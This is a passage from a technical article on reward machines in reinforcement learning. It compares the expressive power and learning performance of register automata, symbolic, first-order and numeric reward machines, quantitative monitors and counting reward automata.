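The same symmetry limits what registers can do. Danieli states that consistently renaming the values in an accepted word gives another accepted word, as long as the constants keep their names. Without constants, a register automaton cannot check "distance above 5", because swapping 3 and 7 throughout a history would not change its result. Guards and registers are separate additions to finite automata, and neither can replace the other. D'Antoni and colleagues combine them in symbolic register automata, whose transitions can apply a guard to the current value and test whether it equals a stored one. Such an automaton can recognise lists of even integers in which the first and last numbers are the same, which neither guards nor registers can do alone.

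"Go back as far as you came" requires only an equality test, provided that each trip reports its total distance. "Go back at least as far as you came" also requires a test of which value is larger. Piórkowski notes that later researchers extended register automata to other relations between values, commonly including order. But *Register automata with linear arithmetic* (2017) warns that adding registers to guarded automata in a straightforward way makes basic questions about them undecidable.

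Kaminski and Tan (2006), in *Regular Expressions for Languages over Infinite Alphabets*, describe register automata as a counterpart of regular languages for infinite alphabets. Over a finite alphabet, finite automata, regular expressions and monadic second-order logic all define the same sets of words, but Piórkowski points out that over data words the various automata and logics often define different sets, and none of them is the single counterpart of the regular languages.

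### Never visiting the same address twice

An automaton with a fixed number of registers cannot make every comparison with the past. Suppose the agent should earn 1 for each visit to a new address and nothing for a repeat, and that a deterministic automaton with r registers gives these rewards. Let the agent visit r + 1 different addresses, none of which is a constant or was in a register at the start. The registers can hold at most r of them, so at least one visited address, v, is not in any register. Choose an address w that the agent has never visited and that is neither a constant nor in a register.

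Whether the agent goes to v or w next, the automaton takes the same transition and gives the same reward, because neither address is a constant or in a register. But the agent has already visited v but not w, so one of the two rewards is wrong. An automaton with three registers can fail as early as the fifth visit.

Murawski and Tzevelekos (2015), in *Automata over Infinite Alphabets*, show that this bound is exact. An automaton with r registers can check that r + 1 values are all different, by storing the first r and comparing the last with each of them, but none can do this for r + 2 values. Their proof also covers nondeterministic automata, which need only one accepting run. They go through an accepting run from the start, replacing values so that at most r + 1 different ones occur. This is possible because whenever the automaton reads a value that is not in a register, at least one of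 the r + 1 values is not in a register either and can take its place. An automaton that accepts a sequence of r + 2 different values therefore also accepts one of the same length in which some value repeats.

Some similar rules need only one register. Murawski and Tzevelekos list "no two neighbouring values are equal", which an automaton can check by storing the latest value and overwriting it at every step. In Danieli's example, the first value must never return, so the automaton stores that value and keeps it. In both cases, the rule fixes in advance which earlier value matters. With "never visit the same address twice", any of the earlier addresses may matter later.

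Danieli shows that a nondeterministic automaton with one register can recognise the opposite condition, accepting exactly the sequences in which some value repeats. It guesses which value will come back, stores it, and accepts when that value appears again. If no value repeats, every guess fails. A reward machine cannot use such guesses directly, because it has to give a definite reward at each step. It could follow all possible guesses at once, but it would then have to store every address the agent has visited. D'Antoni and colleagues note that a nondeterministic register automaton cannot, in general, be turned into an equivalent deterministic one.

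If there are only n addresses, a finite reward machine can do the task, but it needs a separate state for every set of addresses that the agent may have visited. Any two of these sets differ in at least one address, and a visit to that address would be new in one case and a repeat in the other, so the machine can't use the same state for both. It therefore needs 2ⁿ states, or 1,048,576 for 20 addresses. A programmer would more naturally store one bit per address, which takes only n bits but still allows 2ⁿ configurations.

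### Guards that read the environment state

Krug and Neider's Symbolic Reward Machines keep the finite set of states but replace event names with guards on the environment state, so they need no labelling function. Each transition has a guard written in linear real arithmetic, which combines inequalities between weighted sums of variables with "and", "or" and "not". For example, "x ≥ 2 and x < 3" is a guard for one column of the office grid. After each environment step, the machine checks the guards of its current state against the new environment state, takes the transition whose guard is true and outputs that transition's reward. Exactly one transition must apply in every situation.

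A Symbolic Reward Machine has no registers, so its only memory is its current state. It has finitely many guards, and each can be replaced by an event name that a labelling function outputs whenever the guard is true. The result is an ordinary reward machine, so a Symbolic Reward Machine can express only rewards that an ordinary one can express with a suitable labelling function. It is slightly more restricted, because its guards depend only on the new environment state, while a labelling function may also use the previous state and the action.

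Krug and Neider predict from this equivalence that QSRM, their learning algorithm for symbolic machines, should behave identically to Q-learning for ordinary reward machines when both start from the same random seed. QSRM adapts that algorithm to symbolic machines, including the updates for every machine state. Krug and Neider tested the prediction on two tasks in the office: the one with rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for three places in order, and a run through three of the corners. They used the original grid and a continuous version with real-number positions. A third task used a modified version of Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The car had to climb the right-hand mountain, return to the valley and almost stop, and then climb the left-hand one.

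In all of Krug and Neider's comparisons, the algorithms for symbolic and ordinary machines gave identical results. On the grid, both reached the maximum reward. With continuous positions, where neural networks replaced the tables of estimates, both did well but did not reach the maximum. Ordinary Q-learning, which sees only the current position, did poorly. A neural network that received the last 100 states also did poorly, although Krug and Neider judged that this should have been enough to cover every step of the task.

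In practice, a program can infer the guards from experience. Krug and Neider's second algorithm, LSRM, starts with a single-state machine and trains the agent on it. Whenever the environment gives a different reward from the one the machine predicts, LSRM adds the whole trajectory to a list of counterexamples. A constraint solver then looks for a machine with as few states as possible that reproduces every reward on the list, trying one state first, then two, and so on. One version of LSRM requires the user to supply the possible guards, while the other requires only a template, such as a box with unknown edges, and the solver works out the numbers.

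On the office grid, LSRM reached the maximum reward in both versions. For the task with three rewards, it learned machines that gave the same rewards as the true one on every trajectory that could occur. With user-supplied guards, the learned machine had one state fewer than the true one, because the episode ends at the last reward and no separate state is needed after it. With continuous positions and a box template, the edges of one learned box were off by up to about 0.002, so the machine gave the wrong reward in a few thin strips around the edge. Each counterexample shows only that one point lies on the wrong side of an edge, so LSRM can correct the error only after the agent enters a strip by chance.

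Krug and Neider also discuss an earlier design by Zhou and Li that shares the name "symbolic reward machine", but whose guards and rewards can depend on the entire trajectory so far. Such a guard could check "go back as far as you came", but only because it has access to the whole history. Krug and Neider object that sufficiently powerful reward functions of this type make the machine itself unnecessary.

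### Labels that quantify over objects

*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) enriches the labels in another way. The labels of its First-Order Reward Machines can refer to properties of objects, such as "yellow", and to "some" or "all" of the objects that have a property. In the test environment, an agent moves around a grid that contains a goal and two checkpoints in each of several colours. One task is to visit all the yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, and then the goal. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate event for each checkpoint and has to allow for visiting the yellow ones in either order. The first-order machine has only three transitions on the way to the final state, labelled "all yellow", "some blue" and "goal".

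The labelling function outputs a set of facts such as yellow(0), which means that the agent is on checkpoint 0, which is yellow. A label is built with "not", "and" and "or" from facts about particular objects and from quantified statements of the form "for some X, P(X)" or "for all X, P(X)".

These labels are not all evaluated on the current observation alone. The definition treats them differently:

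- A fact about a particular object is true if it is in the latest observation.
- "For some X, P(X)" is true if the latest observation contains P of at least one object.
- "For all X, P(X)" is true if, for every object with the property, P of that object has appeared in some observation since the machine entered its current state.

The agent stands on one checkpoint at a time, so no single observation can show all the yellow ones. Ardon and colleagues therefore give the machine a buffer that collects observations and empties whenever the machine changes state. So if a task requires a blue checkpoint first and then all the yellow ones, yellow checkpoints that the agent visits before the blue one do not count.

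"Some blue" is therefore a true guard. It abbreviates a list of alternatives, "checkpoint 4 or checkpoint 5", and saves transitions but no states. "All yellow" requires memory, because an ordinary reward machine has to use its states to track which yellow checkpoints the agent has visited. For n checkpoints there are 2ⁿ − 1 incomplete sets, counting the empty one, so one state of the first-order machine replaces 3 ordinary states for two checkpoints, 7 for three and 63 for six.

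The information has only moved from the states to the buffer, and the number of configurations is the same as for the ordinary machine. Ardon and colleagues acknowledge this in how they train the agent. In a machine state that waits for an "all" condition, they add one bit per relevant object to what the agent sees, showing whether it has already visited that object. Without these bits, the reward would not be Markovian.

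In any environment with a fixed, finite set of objects, first-order labels make a reward machine more compact but not more expressive. Only the set of facts that have appeared in the buffer matters, and there are finitely many such sets, so an ordinary reward machine can track them with its states. However, the same first-order description works for two yellow checkpoints or two hundred, whereas an ordinary machine fits only one particular set of objects.

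First-order labels cannot replace a register. Each quantified variable belongs to a single statement, so a label cannot refer back to the object that satisfied an earlier one. Labels can express "some customer orders, and later some customer receives a delivery", but they cannot require the two customers to be the same unless the designer names each customer, which again takes one state per address. The buffer doesn't help with repeated visits either, because a label can test only whether it contains all the objects with some property, where its contents are the checkpoints the agent has visited since the last change of state.

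Compactness matters a good deal when a program has to infer the machine. Ardon and colleagues use a logic-based learning system called ILASP, which searches for the smallest machine consistent with the observed histories, and they compare it with an earlier method that uses the same system to learn ordinary reward machines. They give the time that the final search took, the one that found the correct machine:

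| Task | Ordinary machine | First-order machine |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, avoiding lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Any blue, all yellow, number 7, then the goal | None found within an hour | 12.8 s |

The lava task serves as a control because it has no "all" condition. Both machines have the same number of states in that task, and the advantage almost disappears. In the last task, the ordinary machine needs only two more states than the first-order one and twice as many transitions, but this was enough to make the search fail. These problems are small, with only two checkpoints of each colour, and the gap in states should widen quickly as the number of objects grows.

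Ardon and colleagues also tested whether a machine learned with two yellow checkpoints could be reused with four and with six. They train a separate policy for each machine state, so they could keep the policy for walking to the goal and retrain only the one for visiting all the yellow checkpoints. Training this way was much faster than learning everything from scratch. When they retrained both policies from their old values, the gain was smaller, and with six checkpoints it was only marginal. A single policy for the whole machine did not transfer at all. The machine needed no changes, but with six checkpoints the policy for the "all yellow" state had to handle 63 incomplete sets of visited checkpoints, up from 3 with two.

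## When a finite reward machine is enough

The proofs in the last two sections assume that an episode can have any length, that only the machine stores information about the past, and that the reward on a particular step must depend on the count. A task that breaks one of these assumptions can involve counting and still have a finite reward machine.

### Episodes with a maximum length

If every episode ends after at most H steps and the labelling function has finitely many possible outputs, there are finitely many histories. A regular expression can list any set of them, separated by `|`, so every such set is a regular language and every reward that depends on the events has a finite reward machine. The simplest one is a tree with one state for each history of fewer than H steps, and each transition outputs the task's reward for the history it completes.

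If episodes have a maximum length, a finite reward machine can express some rewards that it couldn't otherwise, such as rewarding only visits 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, or giving a reward of n for the nth visit. If episodes last at most 100 steps, a machine with 100 states can express either reward, using one state for each number of earlier visits from 0 to 99.

The tree is usually far larger than necessary. If each step brings a pickup, a delivery or nothing, and H is 20, the tree has about 1.7 billion states. But at most ten pickups and ten deliveries fit into 20 steps, so the parcel machine, which has 2M + 2 states, needs only 22. Merging states helps much less when the agent has to retrace its path. An episode of 22 steps is long enough for any outward route of up to ten moves, and the machine still needs well over a million states to distinguish these routes.

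A maximum length does not guarantee that a finite reward machine is enough if events carry values from an infinite set. For example, the task "Go back as far as you came" takes only two steps, but no finite reward machine can express it.

Bester and colleagues prove the same result for their machines with counters. No counter can grow forever in a bounded episode, so a reward machine can use one state for each combination of machine state and counter values. They argue that this is impractical because the resulting machines are hard to write and nearly impossible to check, and each limit on the count requires a new machine, whereas a single machine with counters works for every limit.

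Their conversion overstates the number of states needed, because it includes combinations of state and counter values that never occur or that have the same future. Suppose the task is to pick up N parcels, scan N and deliver N, with N at most M. During the scans, the machine must track both the number of parcels and the number of scans so far, which gives M(M + 1)/2 pairs. The pairs in which the scans are complete can also serve for the deliveries, because only the number of parcels left to deliver matters then. With M states for the pickups, a start, success and failure, the total is M + M(M + 1)/2 + 3, or 12 states for M = 3 and 5,153 for M = 100. Their conversion, with two counters that can each reach 300 in an episode of 300 steps, gives 90,601 states for every state of the original machine.

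Drawing 5,153 states by hand would still be impractical. Bester and colleagues also measured the cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program) of the code that builds each kind of machine for their office task, and it was much higher for the reward machines. They also point out that a reader cannot tell from a state name such as u₁ whether it stands for "first stage, count 1" or "second stage, count 0". A programmer can avoid much of this by naming the states as pairs and generating them in a loop, which need not get longer as M grows. A reader then has to check the loop, which in effect describes a counter.

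The inability of finite reward machines to count without limit matters little when the counts are small. Bester and colleagues tested two tasks that no finite machine can express in general, but they drew the count at random from 1 to 3 in both, so a finite reward machine could handle every episode. For comparison, they trained agents with such machines, which learned almost exactly as fast as agents with counters. Raising the limit to 4 later would require new states in the reward machine but no change to the machine with counters. Neither agent would yet have learned what to do at the new count, at least if it stored its estimates in a table.

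### Counts that the environment already keeps

Bester and colleagues offer "fetch a coffee for each person in the office" as a simple task that finite-state machines cannot model, because it involves counting. Whether this is true depends on how the number of people reaches the machine. Suppose for now that nobody takes a second coffee. Leaving out the states for success and failure, the machine then needs the following:

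| What the events report | States needed |
|---|---|
| Each delivery, with a fixed number n of people | n |
| Up to M orders, one per person, and then each delivery | 2M |
| Any number of orders, one per person, and then each delivery | No finite machine |
| Only that nobody is left to serve, with any number of people | 1 |

The third version is the only one a reward machine cannot express. It is the parcel task with orders in place of pickups. If the number of people varied and the events included only deliveries, even a machine with counters could not express the task, because it would have nothing to compare the deliveries with.

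The last version works when the environment state already records who has had a coffee. The labelling function reads the states before and after each step, so it can output "all served" when the last person gets a coffee. For the stricter version, where everyone must receive exactly one, it can also output "second coffee" when somebody who already has one gets another. The machine stays in its only non-terminal state until one of these events occurs, then ends with a reward of 1 for "all served" or no reward for "second coffee". The same machine works for any number of people. If each event instead named the person served, the machine would need a state for every incomplete set of people served, as with the yellow checkpoints.

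In this version, the reward is Markovian because it depends only on the current step. Toro Icarte and colleagues state the limits of reward machines in terms of regular expressions over environment steps, so whether a task is within those limits depends on what the state includes. In the full office task used by Bester and colleagues, the agent must collect a random amount of mail, make one coffee for the owner of each item and then deliver everything. The agent observes only its position, so the machine has to count the mail collected. If the state included an inventory, as it often does in warehouse or game software, one event for "right number of coffees" and another for "too many" would be enough.

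The labelling function might also use information that the agent lacks. A simulator could report "all served" without showing the agent how many people are waiting. The rewards would be correct, but they would no longer be Markovian in what the agent sees, and Q-learning would lose its guarantee of finding the best policy. An agent that carries one coffee at a time does not need the missing number, because its best policy is to keep going back and forth until the episode ends. But an agent that has to make all the coffees before delivering any cannot choose well without the number.

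Moving the count into the environment doesn't shrink the learning problem. In a grid with 165 cells and up to ten people waiting, the agent has to learn about each combination of cell and number of people, wherever that number is stored. It may even learn more slowly with the count in the environment, because counterfactual experiences cover only the machine's states. A machine with only one working state yields no extra experiences, so the agent has to learn separately what to do for each number of people.

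### Adding up rewards

A one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 for every delivery makes the undiscounted return equal to the number of deliveries, so it is enough for a designer who wants as many deliveries as possible.

Now suppose the machine gives a reward of +1 for every A and −1 for every B. The undiscounted return is the number of A's minus the number of B's, so it is zero exactly when the two are equal. But this does not reward equality. Three pickups and three deliveries give a return of 0, the same as doing nothing, while three pickups and no deliveries give 3. The agent will therefore collect parcels and keep them. Reversing the signs makes it avoid pickups instead.

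Changing the weights or adding more states to a finite machine cannot produce the same behaviour either. Suppose that, for every n, a finite machine gave n pickups followed by n deliveries a higher undiscounted return than any other number of pickups followed by n deliveries. Because the machine has finitely many states, two different numbers of pickups, i and j, must lead to the same state. Let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the total rewards up to that point. Any deliveries that follow earn the same reward in both cases. With i deliveries, i pickups must have a higher return than j, so Pᵢ must be greater than Pⱼ, but with j deliveries, Pⱼ must be greater than Pᵢ. This is a contradiction, so no such machine exists.

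With discounting, the return no longer gives the count. With γ = 0.9, one delivery at step 5 is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, while two deliveries at steps 10 and 20 together are worth about 0.52. If the agent can make at most one delivery per step, the return stays below 10 however many it makes. Rewards of 1 for each A and −1 for each B no longer cancel out either. A pickup (A) at step 1 and a delivery (B) at step 2 give 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the opposite order gives −0.1.

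Discounting doesn't make matching counts achievable, even though the factor γⁱ carries some information about the number of pickups. As the pickups continue, the machine eventually enters a loop and returns to the same state infinitely often. For the values of i that lead to this state, the return after i pickups and a fixed number of deliveries has the form c + d·γⁱ, where c and d do not depend on i. This expression rises, falls or stays constant as i grows, so it can't peak at a matching number in the middle.

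### Distances as rewards

The reward can also include a number that the environment supplies. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Numeric Reward Machines*, use the distance d between the agent and its next target. Their environment is a grid of 41 by 41 cells without obstacles, where the agent has to visit an object of type a, or a and then b, or a, b and c in order. They compare three machines with the same states:

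- The Boolean machine is an ordinary reward machine that pays 1 at the end of the task.
- The numeric–Boolean machine pays a small reward r whenever the distance decreases and a larger reward R on arrival.
- The numeric machine pays −d after every step, so the penalty shrinks as the agent approaches.

In the numeric machine, the test d = 0 decides when to move to the next state, and the distance d otherwise affects only the reward. A labelling function can turn that test into an ordinary event, and the general version of a reward machine can already output a reward function over environment steps, such as −d. Numeric reward machines therefore cannot express anything that ordinary ones cannot, though they do give more frequent feedback. They also cannot compare the current distance with an earlier one.

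This feedback can change which behaviour is best. Levina and colleagues consider a map with two possible targets in opposite corners, where every move brings the agent closer to one of them and so earns r. An agent that never arrives collects a discounted total of r/(1 − γ), so it will take the shortest path only if r is below R(1 − γ), which is 0.1 for R = 1 and γ = 0.9. With only one target, stepping away earns nothing and stepping back earns r, which raises the limit to R(1 − γ²)/γ, or about 0.21. Both limits fall to zero as γ approaches 1. Without discounting, any positive r would make it worthwhile to pace back and forth for as long as possible. The Boolean machine does not have this problem when γ is below 1, because its only reward loses value with every extra step.

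In the experiments, agents with either of the new machines learned faster than agents with the Boolean machine, even though the Boolean machine used reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. With r = 0.1 and R = 1000, agents using the numeric–Boolean machine learned shortest paths in every task. Agents using the numeric machine at first did so only when there was a single object to visit. For the two longer tasks, Levina and colleagues had to raise the final reward from 0 to 10,000 and 100,000 respectively. They conclude that it is not yet clear whether the numeric machine has an advantage over the numeric–Boolean one. The numeric–Boolean machine did better on maps with one object of each type, and the numeric machine did at least as well on maps with two of each.

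They leave the failure on longer tasks unexplained, but the reward may be the cause. When the agent reaches a, its penalty changes from a small distance to the distance to b, which may be large. Suppose γ is 0.9 and b is 20 steps beyond a. If an agent next to a steps away and back forever, its penalties are 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on, a discounted total of about 15. If it steps onto a and walks to b, the total is about 101. The agent therefore does better by never reaching a, unless the reward at the end is large enough.

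### Degrees of satisfaction

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, go further and store numbers. They use a version of LTLf in which a formula has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The labelling function supplies the degree for each basic property. When the task is to balance a pole on a cart, for example, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as the angle reaches 0.209 radians. "And" takes the smaller of two degrees, and "not" subtracts a degree from 1. "Eventually" takes the highest degree so far, and "always" takes the lowest.

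A quantitative reward monitor computes these degrees as the episode proceeds. It has a finite set of states and a fixed number of registers, which hold values such as the highest degree so far. The reward at each step is one register's value multiplied by a weight. For a safety formula, once the agent violates the formula, the output is a fixed penalty for the rest of the episode.

In the definition, the next state depends only on the current state, so neither the registers nor the labels affect the transitions. Every monitor runs through a chain of states and then repeats a loop of one or two states, whatever the agent does. The safety penalty is also part of the output and does not involve a change of state.

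But the registers influence later rewards, so they are part of the monitor's memory. For example, with "eventually a", the highest degree of a so far might be 0.3 in one history and 0.7 in another. If a has degree 0 on the next step, the rewards are 0.3 and 0.7 (with a weight of 1), so the histories belong to different history classes. If degrees can be arbitrary real numbers, there are infinitely many classes, so no finite reward machine gives the same rewards. The monitors differ in this way from numeric reward machines, whose output uses only the distance at the current step.

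This extra power doesn't include counting, because the registers can take minima and maxima and subtract from 1, but they cannot add. If the labels have finitely many possible degrees, these operations produce only finitely many values, and an ordinary reward machine can use a state for each combination. With degrees in steps of 0.1, "eventually a" needs 11 states. If A and B are either true or false, every register contains 0 or 1, and the monitor is no better than a finite machine at comparing the number of A's with the number of B's.

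Because the registers affect future rewards, the agent generally needs to see them. Adalat and Belardinelli define the product MDP with only the monitor's state and the environment state, and state that a policy over these pairs is enough for optimal behaviour, but this seems to fail in a small example. Suppose the reward at each step is the highest degree of a so far. Chance sends the agent down one of two equally long paths to the same junction, and the highest degree is 0.9 on one path and 0.2 on the other. Turning left at the junction gives one more step, with degree 0.5, and turning right gives two more steps, with degree 0. After 0.9, turning right is better, with a total of 1.8 against 0.9. After 0.2, turning left is better, with 0.5 against 0.4. The environment state and the monitor's state are the same in both cases, so the agent can choose correctly only if it also sees the register.

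Adalat and Belardinelli tested the monitors in 12 standard environments against Boolean monitors, which output a reward only when a formula is true, and against handcrafted reward functions. They measured how much of the task the agent had completed at the end of each episode, a figure that the agent did not see, and averaged it over training. Some of the results were:

| Environment | Handcrafted reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
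|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a jointed arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |

The quantitative monitor did better than the Boolean one in every environment except Frozen Lake, often by only a point or two. It clearly beat the handcrafted reward only in Mountain Car and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The gains were largest in control tasks, where distance to the goal or angle is a good guide to progress. In small grids with obstacles, reducing the distance to the goal can lead the agent towards a dead end, and Adalat and Belardinelli often found true-or-false signals simpler to use there. The large gap in Acrobot is only partly due to the degrees, because the quantitative specification also included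 a reward for upward speed that the Boolean one lacked.

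## Adding counters: counting reward automata

A quantitative reward monitor can store the highest value so far but, unlike a counter, cannot add 1 to it. Bester and colleagues gave reward machines a fixed number of counters and called the result a counting reward automaton. Bester's 2024 master's thesis develops the design further, but contradicts their paper on how fast agents learn with these machines and how much the machines can express.

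### States, counters and the zero test

A counting reward automaton has a finite set of states and k counters. Each counter holds a whole number, starts at 0 and can never fall below 0. The machine's configuration is the pair (u, c), where u is its state and c lists the values of the counters. At each step, the machine uses three pieces of information:

- its state u;
- the set of events σ from the labelling function;
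- the result Z(c) of the zero test, which is 0 for each counter that is zero and 1 for each counter that is not.

Together they determine the next state, the reward, and a fixed integer to add to each counter. The reward is a function over environment steps in the general version and a number in the simpler one.

The machine can test only whether a counter is zero, so a counter at 1 and a counter at 1,000 have the same effect on the next transition. A transition can't depend directly on whether a counter is above 5. The machine can also add only constants to its counters. It can add 1 or 7 when it reads an event, but not a distance that the environment reports or the value of another counter.

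These restrictions keep the description finite. With k counters there are 2ᵏ possible results of the zero test, so a designer specifies at most 2ᵏ transitions for each state and set of events, even though the machine has infinitely many configurations. An ordinary reward machine is the special case in which the counters never change, and writing it this way adds no states or transitions.

The ban on negative counter values is only a small inconvenience. To compare the number of A's with the number of B's when they can occur in any order, a machine can keep the size of the lead in a single counter and use one state for "A is ahead" and another for "B is ahead". When the lead is zero, the next event determines the state.

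### A machine for AᴺBCᴺ

Bester and colleagues explain their machine with a small grid called LetterEnv. One cell shows A for the agent's first N visits and B from then on, and another always shows C. N changes from episode to episode. The agent sees its position and the letter there, and it must produce the event sequence AᴺBCᴺ, which is AABCC for N = 2. As with equal numbers of A and B, no finite reward machine can handle every N.

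The counting machine for this task has one counter and two states besides the end:

| State | Event | Counter before | Change | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | A | any | +1 | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | B | above 0 | 0 | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | C or none | any | 0 | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | C | above 0 | −1 | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | anything else | above 0 | 0 | u₁ | 0 |
| u₁ | anything | 0 | 0 | end | 1 |

On AABCC, leaving out the steps on which the agent walks between letters, it runs as follows:

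| Step | Event | State | Counter | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | u₀ → u₀ | 0 → 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A | u₀ → u₀ | 1 → 2 | 0 |
| 3 | B | u₀ → u₁ | 2 → 2 | 0 |
| 4 | C | u₁ → u₁ | 2 → 1 | 0 |
| 5 | C | u₁ → u₁ | 1 → 0 | 0 |
| 6 | anything | u₁ → end | 0 → 0 | 1 |

The reward comes one step after the agent has finished. At step 5 the counter is 1. The zero test cannot distinguish 1 from 2, so the automaton cannot detect that this was the last C until the next test. If the episode ends at step 5, the agent gets no reward. If it continues, the delay reduces the discounted reward by a tenth when γ = 0.9.

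Adding one more state removes the delay. The first A moves the machine to the new state without changing the counter, so the counter holds N − 1 when B arrives. The machine can then give a reward of 1 as soon as it reads a C with the counter at 0. On AABCC, the counter is 1 at the first C and 0 at the second, so the machine gives the reward at the second C.

The machine also rewards some sequences that do not fit the pattern AᴺBCᴺ. It ignores any C that the agent visits before B, so ACBC earns the reward. A designer who wants to reward only the exact pattern has to add a transition to failure. Such a gap is fairly easy to find when there are six lines to check, but the counter does not prevent it.

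### The product MDP and the bound on the counters

The agent needs to see the counters for the same reason that it needs to see the machine's state. With the machine in u₁, an agent standing on C should come back if the counter is 2 but not if it is 0. The states of the product MDP are therefore triples (s, u, c), which makes the reward Markovian again, so ordinary Q-learning applies. But a table of estimates needs a finite number of rows, and nothing in the machine limits its counters. Bester and colleagues therefore limit the length of an episode to H steps. If m is the largest increment on any transition, no counter can exceed

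Γ = H · m.

Each counter then takes a value from 0 to Γ, so the product MDP contains (Γ + 1)ᵏ combinations of counter values for each pair of environment state and machine state. As the last section explained, the same limit on episodes means that a finite reward machine exists. In the setting where these agents learn, counters therefore make a specification shorter but don't let it express anything new.

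The bound is often much too high because it is calculated as if every step added the largest increment to the counter. If an episode of AᴺBCᴺ lasts at most 100 steps, Γ is 100, which gives 202 combinations of counter value and non-terminal state. But if N is never above 3, the counter never exceeds 3, and at most 8 of these combinations can occur.

### Counterfactual Q-learning

Counterfactual Q-learning extends the method of counterfactual experiences to the counters. After each environment step, the agent updates its estimates for every non-terminal state with every combination of counter values.

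Suppose the agent in LetterEnv is on C and has not yet visited A. All its estimates are 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

1. The agent steps left. From the imagined configuration (u₁, 0), this step would have ended the task with a reward of 1, so the estimate for "left from C, counter 0" rises to 0.5.
2. It steps back onto C. From (u₁, 1), the counter would have fallen to 0, where the best estimate is now 0.5. The estimate for this move with counter 1 becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225.
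3. It makes the same round trip again. The step away from C raises the estimate for leaving C with counter 1 to about 0.10, and the step back gives the estimate for entering C with counter 2 a value of about 0.05.

The agent bases its estimates for each count on its estimates for the next lower count. By the time it first sees an A, it may already have learned much about how to finish.

The drawback is the large number of updates. Two counters bounded by 100 have 101² = 10,201 combinations of values, so a machine with three non-terminal states requires 30,603 updates after every environment step, whereas ordinary Q-learning makes one. Over 100,000 steps, the length of training in Bester's thesis, this comes to about three billion updates.

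Bester and colleagues suggest keeping a list of the counter values that have occurred and looping only over those. If neither counter ever exceeds 3, there are at most 16 combinations and 48 updates per step. This works well when the counts are small and the bound is loose, but it does not help when large counts occur.

Their pseudocode mistakenly runs each counter from 1 to Γ, which gives 10,000 combinations and leaves out every configuration with a counter at 0. The starting configuration is one of these, so an agent that followed the pseudocode literally would never update its estimates for the start of the task. The thesis's version for neural networks starts from 0, which must be what they intended.

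With the zeros included, counterfactual Q-learning converges to an optimal policy for the same reason as the version without counters.

### One counting machine against many reward machines

The main experiment in the paper uses LetterEnv with the pattern AᴺBCDᴺ, where the agent must visit C once and then D as many times as it saw A. Bester and colleagues compared counterfactual Q-learning on a single counting machine with counterfactual experiences on ordinary reward machines, both with and without automatic reward shaping. They measured how many environment steps each method needed to learn a policy that solves the task, and repeated the experiment 40 times.

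The ordinary methods used a separate reward machine for each value of N, and the agent had to learn a new policy for each one. The counting agent learned one policy for all values and needed considerably fewer steps.

Much of this advantage comes from the design of the comparison. Learning the task for N = 2 teaches an agent how to reach A, C and D, but the reward-machine agents could not reuse this for N = 3. A finite reward machine that covers every N up to some maximum would have let them learn a single policy too. When Bester later used such a machine in a comparison on AᴺBCᴺ, the two kinds of agent learned almost equally fast.

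The range of N is also unclear. The paper says that N is uniformly distributed over all the natural numbers, but no such distribution exists, because equal probabilities for infinitely many numbers would add up to either 0 or infinity instead of 1. In the thesis, Bester first describes N as having a geometric distribution, which is possible because larger numbers become less likely. For the actual runs, he drew N uniformly from 1, 2 and 3 so that the agent could finish within an episode. The paper gives no finite range for its 40 trials, though the limited length of the episodes must have imposed one.

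Another experiment in the thesis shows why counterfactual experiences matter more as counts grow. Bester trained neural-network agents with and without these experiences on AᴺBCᴺ, raising N from 1 to 7. The agent without them learned only from episodes in which it completed the task. Random exploration completes the task less often as N rises, so the number of steps this agent needed grew much faster than it did for the other. Bester also measured the total reward passing through each agent's store of experiences per training step. This total fell steeply with N for the agent without counterfactual experiences and stayed nearly constant for the other, whose store always contained some imagined successes.

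### Mail and coffee

In the second task, described in the previous section, the agent collects mail, makes a coffee for each item and delivers everything. The episode ends in failure if the agent breaks a decoration or gets the number of coffees or deliveries wrong.

Bester and colleagues use three non-terminal states (collecting, making coffee and delivering) and two counters. One way to use the counters is to add 1 to both for every item of mail, subtract 1 from the first for each coffee made, and subtract 1 from the second for each delivery. The agent has made too many coffees if it makes one when the first counter is already 0, and too few if it starts delivering while that counter is above 0.

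This is the pattern AᴺBᴺCᴺ, with three matching counts, which a machine with only one stack cannot recognise. Two counters are enough because the machine stores the amount of mail in both, so it still has one copy after counting down the other.

The counting machine stays the same however much mail there is, while the reward machine it is compared with grows with the maximum amount of mail. With two counters, a designer writes at most four entries for each state and set of events, compared with 10,201 if a reward machine has to list every combination of counter values from 0 to 100.

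The paper and the thesis differ on whether the counters also speed up learning. In the paper, Bester and colleagues report that the counting agent learned the office task significantly faster than the reward-machine agents in all cases, averaged over 5 trials. In the thesis, Bester proves that counterfactual Q-learning and the corresponding method for an equivalent reward machine are equally efficient, because their invented experiences match one to one. Each combination of state and counter values corresponds to one reward-machine state and produces the same reward and next step.

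The nearly equal learning speeds mentioned in the last section are the more credible result, because they agree with the proof and come from more runs (100 per method). A counting machine saves the designer work, but it does not by itself reduce the experience an agent needs for tabular learning.

To show that counting machines are easy to specify in plain language, Bester and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to turn "collect exactly one item of mail and deliver it without breaking a decoration" into a formal language and then into an automaton. The resulting automaton was usable, and agents trained with neural networks learned the task from it. But a task with exactly one item is regular, so the automaton needed no counters, and the counting and reward-machine agents performed about the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a language model can write a machine that counts.

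### Three counters and a neural network

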